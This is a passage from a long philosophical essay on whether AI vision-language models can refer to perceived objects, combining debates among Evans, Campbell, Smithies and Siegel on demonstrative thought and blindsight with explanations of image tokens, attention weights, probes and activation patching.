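# Whether AI systems can refer to objects they do not perceive, and how to test what a model attends to

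## What it is to refer to a seen object, and how image-reading models work

Reference is the relation by which a word, a thought or an internal state is about one particular thing. The name "Kilimanjaro" refers to one mountain, and when someone says "that" while looking at an object, the word usually refers to the object. Philosophers since Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell have argued about what makes a word or thought refer to a thing, and about the part perception plays. The same question now applies to AI systems. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, answer questions about the things in photographs, and chatbots discuss objects that their users have only described. Whether the systems' words refer to these objects is partly a philosophical question, but it also depends on facts about how the models work, many of which researchers can measure.

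If someone looks at a chipped mug on a table of white mugs and says "that mug is chipped", the remark is true or false depending on that mug's condition. But the words alone do not identify the mug, since "that mug" could refer to any mug on the table. In *What Is the Role of Consciousness in Demonstrative Thought?*, Declan Smithies (2011) describes a speaker who puts on a blindfold, points at random to one of several white mugs and says that it is white. Smithies holds that this speaker has only a descriptive thought, which is about whatever fits a description, in this case "the mug I am pointing at". With the blindfold off, the speaker can have a demonstrative thought, which depends on currently perceiving the mug.

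### Names, descriptions and demonstratives

The mug's owner might name it "Bertha". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) traces the causal theory of names to Peter Geach, Keith Donnellan and Saul Kripke. On this theory, the owner fixes the name's reference by dubbing the mug, typically while perceiving it. Other people can then pick up the name and use it without being able to identify the mug. A description such as "the mug nearest the window", by contrast, applies to whichever mug fits it, so if someone swaps that mug with another, the description applies to the other mug. A perceptual demonstrative is a use of "this" or "that" to refer to an object the speaker is perceiving.

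Many philosophers deny that "that mug" is short for a description such as "the mug I am now looking at", and *Perceptual Demonstrative Thought* (Crawford 2018) sets out the reasons. Someone who looks out of the window and thinks "that raccoon is wounded" is thinking about the raccoon, not about herself, the present moment or her visual experience. Young children can have such thoughts before they have any concept of perception. The description also fails to pick out one mug when the speaker is looking at several, unless she adds its place on the table. Gareth Evans answered that move with the case of a bottle of pills spilled on a tabletop. A person can often single out a pill's exact place only because she sees the pill lying there, so the description depends on the demonstrative it is meant to replace. This reply is less convincing for four mugs in a row, since "the third from the left"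 identifies a mug without a demonstrative, but it becomes more convincing as the objects become more numerous and scattered.

### Words, thoughts and internal states

People easily confuse what the word "that" refers to with what the speaker's thought is about, or with what some state inside the speaker carries information about. All three are usually the same object, but they can differ.

David Kaplan imagined a speaker at a desk who points behind himself, without turning round, to where his picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap always hangs, and says that it shows one of the greatest philosophers of the century. Somebody has replaced it with a picture of the American politician Spiro Agnew. Kaplan concluded that the speaker has said something false about the Agnew picture, although he had the Carnap picture in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alex Radulescu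 disagrees and holds that the word the speaker uses while pointing refers to the Carnap picture. Their dispute makes sense only if what the word refers to is a separate question from what the speaker has in mind.

An account of what thoughts are about need not mention words. For example, Imogen Dickie's *4. 'This'*, a post about her book *Fixing Reference*, starts with a person who attends to a grapefruit and forms a body of "that" beliefs about its colour and other properties. On her view, those beliefs are about the object they will match, barring bad luck, given how the person formed them.

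Carrying information about an object is a much weaker relation than referring to it. Smoke reliably indicates fire, and in that sense means fire, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals* denies that smoke represents fire. A single signal can also carry information about many things at once. The light that reaches a camera sensor from the chipped mug carries information about the mug, but equally about the lamp, the lens and the colour of the table, and we would not say that the sensor reading refers to the mug.

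Suppose a user types "that mug is chipped, is it safe?" and a chatbot with no camera replies "that mug could cut your lip". An English speaker reading the exchange would take the reply to be about the user's mug, and the words may well refer to it. It does not follow that the chatbot has a thought about the mug, or that some particular state inside the chatbot carries information about it, though experiments can investigate whether there is such a state.

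### Fixing and enabling

Assuming the speaker at the table does refer to the chipped mug, the next question is what that reference depends on. Siegel (2002), in *The Role of Perception in Demonstrative Reference*, asks which conditions guarantee that a word used this way has the referent it has. The usual candidates are the speaker's intentions, her gestures, and what is salient in the conversation.

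Pointing, salience and the speaker's intentions each run into trouble as accounts of what fixes the reference of a word like "that". A pointing finger is ambiguous, and a person who asks "what was that?" after a bright flash at the window need not point at anything. Salience can differ between speaker and listener. Intentions can conflict, as in a case that Siegel takes from Marga Reimer. A woman sees her keys lying beside her officemate's, grabs for her own, and says "These are mine" just as her hand closes on the wrong set. Both philosophers agree that she has referred to the officemate's keys. Reimer concludes that the grabbing fixed the reference. Siegel replies that Reimer has overlooked an intention anchored in the feel of the keys in the woman's hand, and that perceptually anchored intentions of this kind fix the reference when the speaker perceives the object. Devitt denies that intentions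 fix reference at all, and holds that a causal link between the person and the object in the focus of her perception does.

Whatever determines which object a speaker refers to does more than enable her to think of it. The kitchen light enables her to see the chipped mug, but it falls on all the mugs alike, so it can't determine which one she means. The same is true of her working eyes and her knowledge of English.

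Fixing a referent is also different from supplying a meaning. *How Perception Fixes Reference* (Mulligan, 1997) starts from this distinction, which comes from Kripke. The direction of a speaker's gaze may settle which mug she is talking about, even though "that mug" does not mean "the mug in the direction of my gaze". Evans similarly remarked that the thinker's actual gaze, rather than the idea of gazing at something, determines which object a thought is about.

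Seeing may merely enable people to think of the mug, in which case some other channel might do the same for a machine. But anyone who thinks that seeing determines which mug the thought is about must either explain what could determine it in a machine that does not see, or deny that anything does.

### Four situations for an AI system

After a user tells an AI system about a mug in text, the system might write "that mug is chipped". The system receives only words, though their causal history runs back through the user to the mug. Mulligan claims that a hearer who does not perceive the object a speaker is pointing at grasps only a general thought, not the speaker's thought about that particular object. If this is true of people, it is hard to see why a text-only model would do better. But anyone who thinks speakers can pass reference on to one another will dispute Mulligan's claim.

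Suppose instead that the user uploads a photograph of the mug. Light from the mug shaped the pixels when the photograph was taken, but somebody may have mended the mug or thrown it away since. Crawford describes perceptual demonstrative thoughts as depending on continuing episodes of perceptual acquaintance with the object, which a photograph does not obviously supply. With a photograph, "that" could also refer to either the mug or the picture of it.

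A model that receives a live camera feed is closer to the position of the person at the table. If someone turns the mug so that the chip faces the wall, the next frames show the mug in its new position.

Finally, the user may ask about a photograph that never arrived, perhaps because the upload failed. The model has received no image of the mug, yet it may still describe the photograph confidently and in detail, an error called mirage.

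Philosophers have discussed human versions of some of these situations. In what Crawford calls an empty case, a person hallucinates a raccoon and takes herself to be thinking "that raccoon is wounded". Evans and John McDowell hold that she has no such thought, only the illusion of one. Tyler Burge holds that she has the same thought she would have had if a raccoon were there, but that it doesn't apply to anything. The missing photograph looks like an empty case, except that the hallucinating person has an experience, and whether a model has anything comparable is a separate question.

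In a duplicate case, an indistinguishable second raccoon stands where the first would have stood. Evans and McDowell say that the content of the thought changes and Burge says that it stays the same, but on either view the thought is about whichever animal is there. A similar case arises with photographs, since pictures of two different mugs could match in every pixel. Given the same pixels and question, a model computes the same internal states (apart from small numerical variation), so those states alone cannot determine which mug its answer is about. If anything determines this, it must include the photograph's history.

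### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose the user uploads a picture of the table and asks "Is any mug chipped?" *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines a typical vision-language model as having three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into a sequence of vectors, a projector that converts those vectors into the language model's format, and the language model itself.

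The encoder first cuts the image into small squares called patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, could classify images very well from a plain sequence of patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3, for example, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches.

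The encoder flattens the pixel values of each patch into a list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how the vectors then go through layers in which each vector takes in information from the others, so that it ends up holding both local detail and information about the whole scene. The vector for a bare patch of table may therefore carry some information about the chip, so deleting the vectors at the chip's location may not completely remove the chip from the model's input.

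Gemma 3 next averages neighbouring vectors to form a 16 by 16 grid of 256 image tokens. An image token is the vector that stands for one patch or, here, one block of patches. Each token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels. A mug 150 pixels wide and high would touch between nine and sixteen of these squares, and a chip ten pixels wide would usually fall inside one. Other models compress less. For example, Qwen3-VL merges two-by-two blocks of patches, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

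The projector gives the image tokens the right width, and they then join the words of the question in one sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), summarising the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, describes the patch vectors as sitting in the language model's context like any other token's embedding (the vector that stands for a word or piece of a word).

At every position in this sequence the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Paperno (2026), in *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, puts its typical length at about 4,000 numbers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it. In the notation of *Beyond Token Stacking* (2026), slightly simplified, a layer makes two additions to the vector x:

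x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + FFN(Norm(x′))

Norm rescales the vector. Attention brings in information from other positions, and FFN, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Since each layer adds to the running sum, researchers can inspect or change the stream at any depth.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The model outputs only text, and the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) notes that such models are not trained to predict image tokens. Each new word depends on the image, the question and the words already produced, as *CWCD* (2026) describes for a system that writes chest X-ray reports. A fluent answer about a chipped mug could therefore depend heavily on the question and only slightly on the picture.

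Some models differ from this layout by taking in image information at more than one depth. Qwen3-VL injects features from several layers of the vision encoder into corresponding layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines nine such models and finds three designs. If an experimenter blanks the image tokens only at the input of such a model, image information can still enter at later layers.

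### The attention formula

The attention step comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

For each position, the model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the residual stream. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked into matrices, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every query and key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The output at each position is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these numbers.

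An example sequence has three tokens: one image token on the chipped mug, one on an intact mug, and the word "mug", whose vector the model is updating. Here d is 4, so √d is 2, and the query of the word "mug" is (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Score | Score/√d | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipped mug (image) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| Intact mug (image) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
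| "mug" (word) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (5, 5) |

The weights are e² ≈ 7.39, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, each divided by their sum of 11.11. The output is 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 10) + 0.09 × (5, 5), or about (7.1, 2.9). The model multiplies this output by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream of the word "mug".

Without the division by √d, the weights would have been 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Long keys tend to give large scores, and *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the division on the suspicion that large scores push the softmax into a range where training makes little progress.

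The numbers in the weight column are attention weights. Each measures how much one token's update draws on another token, and the other token's value vector determines what the update gets from it. If the value of the chipped-mug token were (0, 0), its weight would still be 0.67, but it would contribute nothing. A real model has many sets of weights. Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 has 34 layers.

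### Probes, ablation and activation patching

Three techniques for examining the inside of a model recur in this research, and Paperno gives plain definitions of them.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to detect a property from a model's internal activations, the vectors at a given layer and position. For the mugs, one could collect the activations from a thousand photographs, label each photograph "chipped" or "intact", and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds on new photographs, the activations contain information about whether a mug is chipped, but the model may not use that information.

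Ablation means removing a component to see what changes. The researcher might replace the image tokens that cover the chipped mug with zeros or an average vector, then ask the question again. A changed answer is evidence that something in the removed part mattered, although the unusual input may itself have caused the change.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes as predicted. For example, a researcher might use two photographs that differ only in whether the left or the right mug is chipped, and ask the model which mug is chipped. The researcher stores the activations from the left-chip photograph, runs the model on the right-chip photograph, and replaces the activations at one layer and position with the stored ones. If the answer moves from "right" towards "left", the activations at that layer and position carry information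 about which mug is chipped, and the answer depends on them, at least for this pair of photographs.

### Three things called attention

When philosophers say that the person at the table attends to the chipped mug, they often mean conscious attention, the singling out of an object in experience, which John Campbell calls "experiential highlighting". Smithies separates this from a functional notion common in psychology, on which attention is whatever selects information for further processing, with or without any experience. Attention weights are closer to the functional notion but don't fully match it, because each weight belongs to one head in one layer, and a later layer may not use the information that head brought in.

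When people ask where a model was looking, they usually mean the used region, which is the part of the image on which the answer causally depends, as shown by an intervention. Suppose the model answers "yes, one mug is chipped", with heavy attention weights on the damaged rim. A researcher retouches the photograph so that the rim is whole and asks again. If the model now answers "no", the rim belonged to the used region. If it still answers "yes", this test gives no evidence that the answer depended on the chip, even though the attention weights there were heavy.

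## The view that reference to a seen object requires conscious perception

Many philosophers hold that a demonstrative thought about a seen object requires conscious perception of it, meaning that there is something it is like for the thinker to see the object. A researcher can show that a chipped rim belongs to the used region without asking whether the model experiences anything. On this view, no such result shows that the model is thinking about the mug in the way the person at the table is.

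John Campbell and Declan Smithies have argued at length, for different reasons, that reference to a seen object requires conscious perception of it. Barkasi, in *The Role of Experience in Demonstrative Thought* (2019), lists Valberg, Johnston, Siegel and Dickie as others who suggest that visual experience is necessary for demonstrative thought about seen objects. Kelly, in *Reference and Attention* (2004), doubts this requirement, and Wayne Wu rejects it.

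### What the blindfold leaves open

The case for the requirement starts with Smithies's example of a blindfolded speaker pointing at a mug. Until he takes the blindfold off, he has only a descriptive thought about it, "the mug I am pointing at", which he could have even if he were pointing at an empty shelf. He could not have a demonstrative thought about a mug that wasn't there. Evans quoted G. E. Moore's remark that nobody understands a proposition about "that thing" without seeing the thing.

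But taking off the blindfold both lets information from the mug reach the speaker and gives him an experience of the mug. Someone who thinks the information is enough for reference can agree with everything said about the example. To argue that consciousness is required, one needs a case in which the speaker gets the information without the experience.

### Blindsight and super-blindsight

Blindsight looks like such a case. Damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process most signals from the eyes, usually leaves a person blind in part of the visual field. Some patients can still respond to things shown there. Lawrence Weiskrantz flashed lights in the blind area of a patient known as D.B. and asked him to guess where they had been. As Barkasi recounts, D.B. pointed to the places with striking accuracy and guessed the orientation of lines well above chance. When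 D.B. learned his results, he was surprised and insisted he had only been guessing. The standard explanation is that a minority of the nerve fibres from the eye bypass the damaged area and reach later visual areas.

A blindsighted patient cannot answer an open question about what is in front of him. He does well only when the experimenter offers him a choice, such as "X or O?". In *What Is the Role of Consciousness in Demonstrative Thought?*, Smithies suggests that such a patient can think about the stimulus by description, as the thing the experimenter is asking about, much as the blindfolded speaker thinks of the mug.

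This seems to support the requirement, but the patient lacks more than experience. He also cannot use the information on his own initiative, which might be what prevents the demonstrative thought. Ned Block imagined a patient who lacks only the experience, a "super-blindsighter" who has learned to prompt himself to guess what is in his blind area without anyone asking. Smithies imagines one who does not guess at all, because confident beliefs about the objects just come to him. In Block's terms, this person has access consciousness, since the information is available for reasoning, action and speech, but lacks phenomenal consciousness, since there is nothing it is like for him to see the objects.

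Some researchers doubt that real blindsight is unconscious. Barkasi cites Phillips and others, who suggest that these patients may retain some visual experience in the blind area. If they do, the requirement loses its best real-life illustration. But the dispute is about what would be true of the super-blindsighter, who is imaginary.

A super-blindsighter of Block's self-prompting kind could say "that mug is chipped" when the chipped mug is in his blind area. According to Barkasi, most people who imagine being him judge that he could not have a demonstrative thought about the mug. I doubt anyone should rely much on that judgement alone, because it comes from imagining a condition that nobody has had.

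The judgement needs a theory behind it, and Evans, Campbell and Smithies offer different ones.

### Evans: information put to use

Evans held that perception makes demonstrative thought possible by providing an information link, a causal channel that carries information from the object to the thinker. In his view, the thinker must also be able to form beliefs about the object, locate it in space, and track it as it moves.

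Smithies accepts only the condition about beliefs. He points out that people can have demonstrative thoughts about an object whose position they misperceive, or one that moves too suddenly for them to follow. Locating an object is also not always a separate achievement, since in Evans's case of the spilled pills the thinker's idea of the exact place is just "where that pill is".

The condition about beliefs requires the thinker to be disposed to treat information from the object as bearing directly on her "that mug" beliefs, with no background belief in between. Someone who sees a chip in the mug directly comes to believe that the mug is chipped, whereas the ordinary blindsighted patient has to infer this from the experimenter's question.

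These conditions don't include consciousness. Evans denied that perceptual information has to be conscious, and thought that evolution could have produced an organism that acted on such information long before there were any conscious subjects. So the super-blindsighter seems to meet the conditions, because he has the link and forms beliefs directly from it.

Evans's theory of consciousness complicates this. He held that perceptual information becomes conscious when it feeds "a thinking, concept-applying, and reasoning system" as well as guiding behaviour. This is a functionalist theory, on which a state is conscious because of what it does. If the super-blindsighter forms demonstrative thoughts, his perceptual information feeds such a system, so his perception is conscious. Evans therefore agrees with Campbell and Smithies that demonstrative thought never occurs without conscious perception.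 But on his theory, experience is not a separate condition that must be met before the thought is possible.

Smithies thinks this gets the connection backwards. If perception is conscious only when it feeds a system that uses concepts, then chimpanzees probably have no conscious perception, because their thinking is unlikely to meet Evans's own high standard for having concepts. One could lower the standard to any central system that controls action, but such a system might consist entirely of unconscious states, and Smithies gives the example of the internal maps that insects navigate by. He also objects that, on this theory, experience no longer helps to explain how we can think about the mug, since being conscious just is being used in such thoughts. A committed functionalist may not mind that last objection, because the information and its use still explain how we can think about the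 mug, but the objection about chimpanzees is harder for Evans to answer.

### Campbell: knowing which one

Campbell begins his argument in *Reference and Consciousness* (2002) with what it takes to understand someone else's use of "that". Suppose you are at a crowded dinner table and your neighbour says something about "that woman". You see a sea of faces and can't pick out the one he means, so you don't know whom he is talking about. Campbell then supposes that, like a blindsighted patient, you can reliably guess what the woman is wearing and eating, and can point to her. As long as your experience remains a sea of faces, Campbell says, there is an ordinary sense in which you don't know who she is.

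There also seems to be an ordinary sense in which you do know, since you can locate the woman, follow her across the room and describe her correctly. Smithies credits this objection to Kelly. Campbell can answer that something is still missing, but he then has to say what it is and why "that woman" requires it.

His answer depends on what he calls the classical view, that knowing which thing a demonstrative refers to is what causes and justifies the way a person uses it, including how she checks claims about the thing and acts on them. When the person at the table wonders whether "that mug" is chipped, her conscious attention to the mug is what leads her to inspect that mug and justifies her doing so. Campbell concludes that conscious attention provides her knowledge of what "that mug" refers to.

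Campbell thinks that conscious attention selects the target and unconscious processing does the rest. Kelly describes a patient, D.F., who cannot see the shape of a coffee mug but opens her hand to the right width when she reaches for it, so unconscious processing evidently controls her grip. Smithies illustrates Campbell's view with a task that Shimon Ullman studied, in which a person judges whether an x lies inside a closed loop. Ullman proposed that the visual system "colours in" the area around the x, spreading outwards until it meets a boundary. If the spreading comes to an end, the x is enclosed. The process needs a starting point, and Campbell claims that conscious attention supplies it.

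The super-blindsighter is a problem for this view. His reports about the mug are reliable, so something other than conscious attention must be selecting it as a target. Defenders of the view need to explain why that unconscious selection couldn't give him knowledge of reference.

Campbell replies that it would not give him the right conception of the mug. We think of a mug as more than a set of dispositions, such as being graspable or liable to roll. We think of it as the thing that has them and explains them. Campbell holds that we can think of objects this way only because conscious experience relates us directly to the objects themselves. A blindsighted person who reaches out and grasps the mug doesn't understand why he succeeded, and Campbell thinks this is why we say he is only guessing.

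Smithies grants that the blindsighted person may lack this conception, but questions whether Campbell has explained why. Perhaps experience merely represents the mug as having a nature of its own, in which case no direct relation is needed. If one is needed, it might be unconscious. Zenon Pylyshyn has proposed that early vision contains a small number of "visual indexes", which each lock on to an object and follow it without representing its location or any other property. Whether human vision works this way is an empirical question, but if it could, a direct relation to an object does not have to be conscious.

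Smithies also uses the sea of faces example to object to Campbell. The woman is part of your experience, so you are consciously related to her, and your experience helps to select her as the target of your accurate guesses. Both roles that Campbell assigns to conscious attention are therefore filled, even though you are not consciously attending to her. If you still can't think "that woman", Campbell's theory doesn't explain why.

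### Smithies: experience as a reason for belief

Smithies reaches the same conclusion by way of justification. His argument has two premises:

1. A person has a demonstrative concept of an object only if she has information about it that gives her immediate justification for beliefs about it.
2. Information about an object gives her immediate justification only if she consciously experiences the object.

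So she has a demonstrative concept of the object only if she consciously experiences it. Immediate justification does not rest on other beliefs, such as a belief that her eyesight is good. She can still lose this justification, for example by learning that the mug is a hologram.

To support the first premise, Smithies distinguishes concepts from other mental representations. According to David Marr's theory of vision, the visual system represents "zero-crossings", a technical feature of images that it uses early in processing. Hardly anyone has the concept of a zero-crossing, even if every sighted person's visual system represents them. Smithies holds that a concept is a representation with a role in rational thinking, where it makes sense to ask whether a step is justified. Evans had said that a person with a demonstrative concept forms beliefs directly from perceptual information. If doing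 so is rational, the information must justify those beliefs directly.

The second premise rests on a comparison with Norman, a character invented by Laurence BonJour. Norman is a reliable clairvoyant who finds himself believing that the President is in a certain place. He is right, but he has no reason to think he is clairvoyant. BonJour and Smithies judge his belief to be no more justified than a blind guess. Smithies says the same about the beliefs of the super-blindsighter, who is accurate and sure of them, but from whose point of view only the feeling of confidence distinguishes them from guesses.

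Smithies denies that the super-blindsighter's real problem is that he doesn't know where his beliefs come from. His reason is that three-year-olds often can't tell whether they learned something by seeing it or by being told, and yet seeing a thing justifies what they believe about it. He also imagines a "super-duper-blindsighter" who has reliable beliefs about his own unconscious perceptions, and argues that these extra beliefs would be as unfounded from the man's perspective as the original ones.

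Kelly describes a harder case. For years, nurses tell a man with blindsight whether his guesses are right, until he trusts his guesses just as a sighted person trusts her eyes. Kelly thinks we might then say that the man knows which object he is detecting. He finds support in Wilfrid Sellars, who held that a report expresses knowledge if it is reliable and the speaker recognises that it is. Kelly isn't certain that meeting these conditions is enough, but he is certain that the suggestion isn't absurd.

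Smithies's answer is that the man's beliefs are now justified, but only through his background belief that he is reliable, so the justification is not immediate and he still has no demonstrative concept. This is consistent, but it depends heavily on what "immediate" means. After twenty years, the man may no longer think about his track record when he reaches for a mug. Smithies would have to say that the man's belief about the mug still depends on that record, whereas a sighted person's belief doesn't depend on any track record.

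The deeper disagreement is about justification. Smithies assumes that justification depends only on what is accessible from the thinker's own perspective, because that is all a thinker can use when reflecting on what to believe. Many philosophers think a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer can't tell that it is reliable. They will reject the verdict on Norman, and with it the second premise. So anyone who uses Smithies's argument against machine reference also has to defend a contested theory of justification.

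Smithies extends the argument from experience to attention. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Smithies thinks a person can experience a thing without noticing it, like the sound of a drill that she notices only when it stops, and he rejects the conclusion some philosophers draw that we experience only what we attend to. On his view, experience gives her justification and attention allows her to use it. Without attention, people also combine features wrongly. Anne Treisman found that distracted people shown a green T and a red O sometimes report a red T. To move from "that is red" and "that is a T" to "that is a red T", a person has to be justified in taking both thoughts to be about one thing. Smithies holds that she needs conscious attention to form a justified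 belief that they are.

### Siegel: an intention anchored by perception

Siegel uses the name Limited Intentionism for the claim that perceptually anchored intentions fix what the word "that" refers to. It says that when an object perceptually appears to a speaker, the word refers to the object if and only if the speaker has a perceptually anchored intention to refer to it by that word. Campbell and Smithies instead ask what makes thought about the object possible.

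Siegel explains anchoring with two examples. In one, you see some keys in front of you and say "These are mine", meaning the keys you see. In the other, you are looking straight at your keys but don't recognise them. You believe yours are behind you, so you point backwards and say "These are my keys". In both cases you see your keys and intend to refer to them, but only in the first does seeing them put you in a position to refer to them.

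The rule clearly determines what a speaker refers to when he is confused about who or what he is looking at. In an example from Howard Wettstein, a man sees Smith raking leaves in the distance and mistakes him for Jones, who has just had heart surgery. He says, "That is a self-destructive man." The speaker has Jones in mind, but his perceptually anchored intention is to refer to the man he sees, so "that" refers to Smith.

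Siegel's view is less definite about what a speaker refers to when perception anchors the speaker to two things. Siegel imagines a tie salesman who reaches into a cabinet and touches a blue tie. Through the glass he sees a colleague's hand on a red tie, mistakes the hand for his own, and says "This one is red". Siegel thinks he has referred either to both ties or to neither, and that her view is compatible with either answer.

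Limited Intentionism does not by itself settle whether the anchoring perception must be conscious, or whether a super-blindsighter could anchor an intention to the mug. Siegel describes the anchor as current perceptual *experience*, but the ability she emphasises is telling an object apart from its surroundings, which people fail to do when a chameleon is well camouflaged. A person might conceivably tell an object apart from its surroundings unconsciously. Siegel leaves the explanation of anchoring to the philosophy of perception.

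Siegel also describes a blindfolded speaker who points at random, happens to point at a ball, and says "That ball is dirty". She finds it hard to deny that his words could refer to the ball. Smithies says that a person in this position has no demonstrative thought. They can both be right, because a word can refer to an object even when the speaker's thought is merely descriptive. Siegel doesn't try to say what fixes reference in such cases, and she sees no reason to expect one mechanism for every use of "that".

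### How close is the connection?

Campbell says that conscious attention provides knowledge of which object is meant. Responding to Campbell's *Reference as Attention* (2004), Kelly first asks whether attention is enough for this knowledge. In an example he takes from Evans, two identical steel balls hang from a point on the ceiling and whirl around each other too fast to follow. A person can stare at both and still be unable to think about one rather than the other. Kelly also cites patients with Balint's syndrome, a result of brain damage, who see only one object at a time. Shown a red X and a blue O, such a patient may see a blue X. The patient attends to what he sees, but there may be no fact about which of the two objects he is attending to.

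Campbell could say that these people are not really attending to an object, since they can't track it or see it as it is. So Kelly describes a viewer with normal vision. He seems to see a mug in front of him, and there is one there, but because of mirrors, the light reaching his eyes comes from an identical mug behind him. However hard he attends, he can't tell which mug he is seeing.

A defender of Campbell might reply that the viewer does know which mug he means, the one he sees, and is wrong only about where it is. In any case, all three examples concern whether attention is sufficient. One can accept all three and still hold that conscious attention is necessary, which is the claim that counts against a system without experience. Kelly's only case against necessity is the trained blindsighted man.

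Kelly suspects that Campbell may mean something weaker, that in normal cases a person who consciously attends to an object can refer to it. He finds this hard to dispute but also hard to test. If attention guides grasping, distracting people should make them worse at it, and researchers can check this by measuring how wide people open their hands. It is much less clear what they could measure to tell whether a person was thinking about the right mug.

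Austen Clark objects that Campbell makes the mechanisms of attention smarter than they are, or could be, and that more realistic mechanisms would yield less knowledge of reference than Campbell claims. Brinck makes a similar objection in more detail in her review of Campbell's book. She argues that eye movements and other unconscious processes do most of the selecting in vision, and that conscious attention comes in later. For example, when someone crosses a bedroom to answer the phone, her visual system prioritises the things lying on the floor over the colour of the sheets, although she may be aware only of the ringing phone. *Dizyunktivizm i fenomenologiya vnimaniya* (2023) adds that Campbell relies on an outdated picture of attention as a spotlight and has difficulty explaining unconscious attention.

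These objections weaken Campbell's account of how consciousness contributes to reference more than they weaken his claim that it is necessary, which Brinck herself finds hard to contest. They weaken Smithies's view much less, because he gives consciousness a separate role in justifying beliefs and can therefore accept that unconscious processes set the target.

Barkasi defends part of Campbell's account, arguing that visual experience supplies information we use to direct our attention voluntarily. We can easily shift attention to a dot near the centre of our gaze but find it hard to shift it to a dot at the edge, where experience is less detailed. In macaque monkeys, the visual pathway associated with conscious seeing also connects to part of the brain region that controls such shifts.

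But a second pathway, associated with unconscious control of action, also connects to that region, so Barkasi thinks something other than experience might be able to direct attention to a particular object. He suggests telling a blindsighted patient to shift his attention to the highest object in the blind area. The patient would presumably protest that he can't, but if he tried, experimenters could look for measurable signs that his attention had moved. Barkasi knew of no evidence either way. A positive result would show that a person can direct attention to a particular object without experiencing it, which would undermine Campbell's reason for the requirement but not Smithies's.

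### A system without experience

A vision-language model that has no experience would be more like the super-blindsighter than like D.B., because it answers open questions about a photograph without a list of options. But the super-blindsighter can think about the mug by description, using concepts he acquired through years of conscious perception, and the model would have no such history.

Evans would answer the question about the model largely by looking at how it functions. He would ask whether information from the mug feeds directly into a system that forms beliefs and combines concepts freely, and whether that system can locate the mug and keep track of it. If a model with a live camera met all these conditions, Evans would have to say that it had demonstrative thoughts and also that it perceived the mug consciously. On his view, no system can have such thoughts without conscious perception.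 A philosopher who keeps his information link but drops his theory of consciousness can allow for such a system, and Raftopoulos and Müller defend a view of this kind.

Campbell's theory implies that the model cannot refer demonstratively to the chipped mug. Its attention weights may concentrate on the mug and bring the mug's features into the answer, but this is selection of information "remote from consciousness", which he says is not the attention that demonstratives require. At most, the model would be like the dinner guest who guesses well, but without the guest's experience of the sea of faces.

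On Smithies's view, too, the model would have no demonstrative concept of the mug, however accurate its answers. If its developers gave it evidence of its reliability, such as its scores on vision tests, it would be in the position of Kelly's trained patient, whose justification depends on a belief about his track record. The model may even be worse off than the patient. Smithies raises, but does not settle, the question of how much of our conceptual thought ultimately depends on demonstrative thought. If most of it does, a system that has never had an experience may have few concepts of any kind, and might not be able to think about the mug by description either. His argument is still compatible with internal states that pick out and follow individual objects. He allows that early vision may contain demonstrative representations like Pylyshyn's indexes, because he does not count them as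 concepts.

If the model does not perceive the mug, Siegel's Limited Intentionism does not apply, and the model's words might refer to the mug in some other way. Siegel cites Colin McGinn's example of an assembly-line inspector who says "This car is roadworthy" while pointing at a car he isn't looking at. So the words of the chatbot with no camera might refer to the user's mug even if Campbell and Smithies are right about demonstrative thought. If the model does count as perceiving the mug, it would also need an intention to refer to it, and whether language models have intentions is disputed.

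## The view that an unconscious link to the object is enough

Before the person at the table can think that a mug is chipped, her visual system has to separate that mug from the table and from the other mugs. This takes a fraction of a second, and she isn't aware of how it happens. Some philosophers argue that this processing already connects her with one particular mug, and that this connection determines which mug her thought "that mug is chipped" is about. On their view, conscious attention comes too late to determine this.

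### Visual indexes and object files

Pylyshyn's visual indexes are the simplest version of such a link. In *Perception, Attention and Demonstrative Thought*, Nogueira de Carvalho (2020) explains that, on this theory, evolution made early vision sensitive to certain clusters of properties because those clusters usually belonged to ordinary material objects in our ancestors' surroundings. When an object with such a cluster comes into view, it automatically captures a free index. The person does not have to look for the object, choose it or describe it. She has about four indexes, and several objects can each capture one at the same time.

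The index then stays with its object as the object moves. Pylyshyn compares the indexes to the fingers of Plastic Man, a comic-book superhero who can keep a finger on each of several moving things. Even if Plastic Man felt nothing through his fingertips, he could think about the thing under this finger or that one. An index gives the visual system a similar way to pick out an object.

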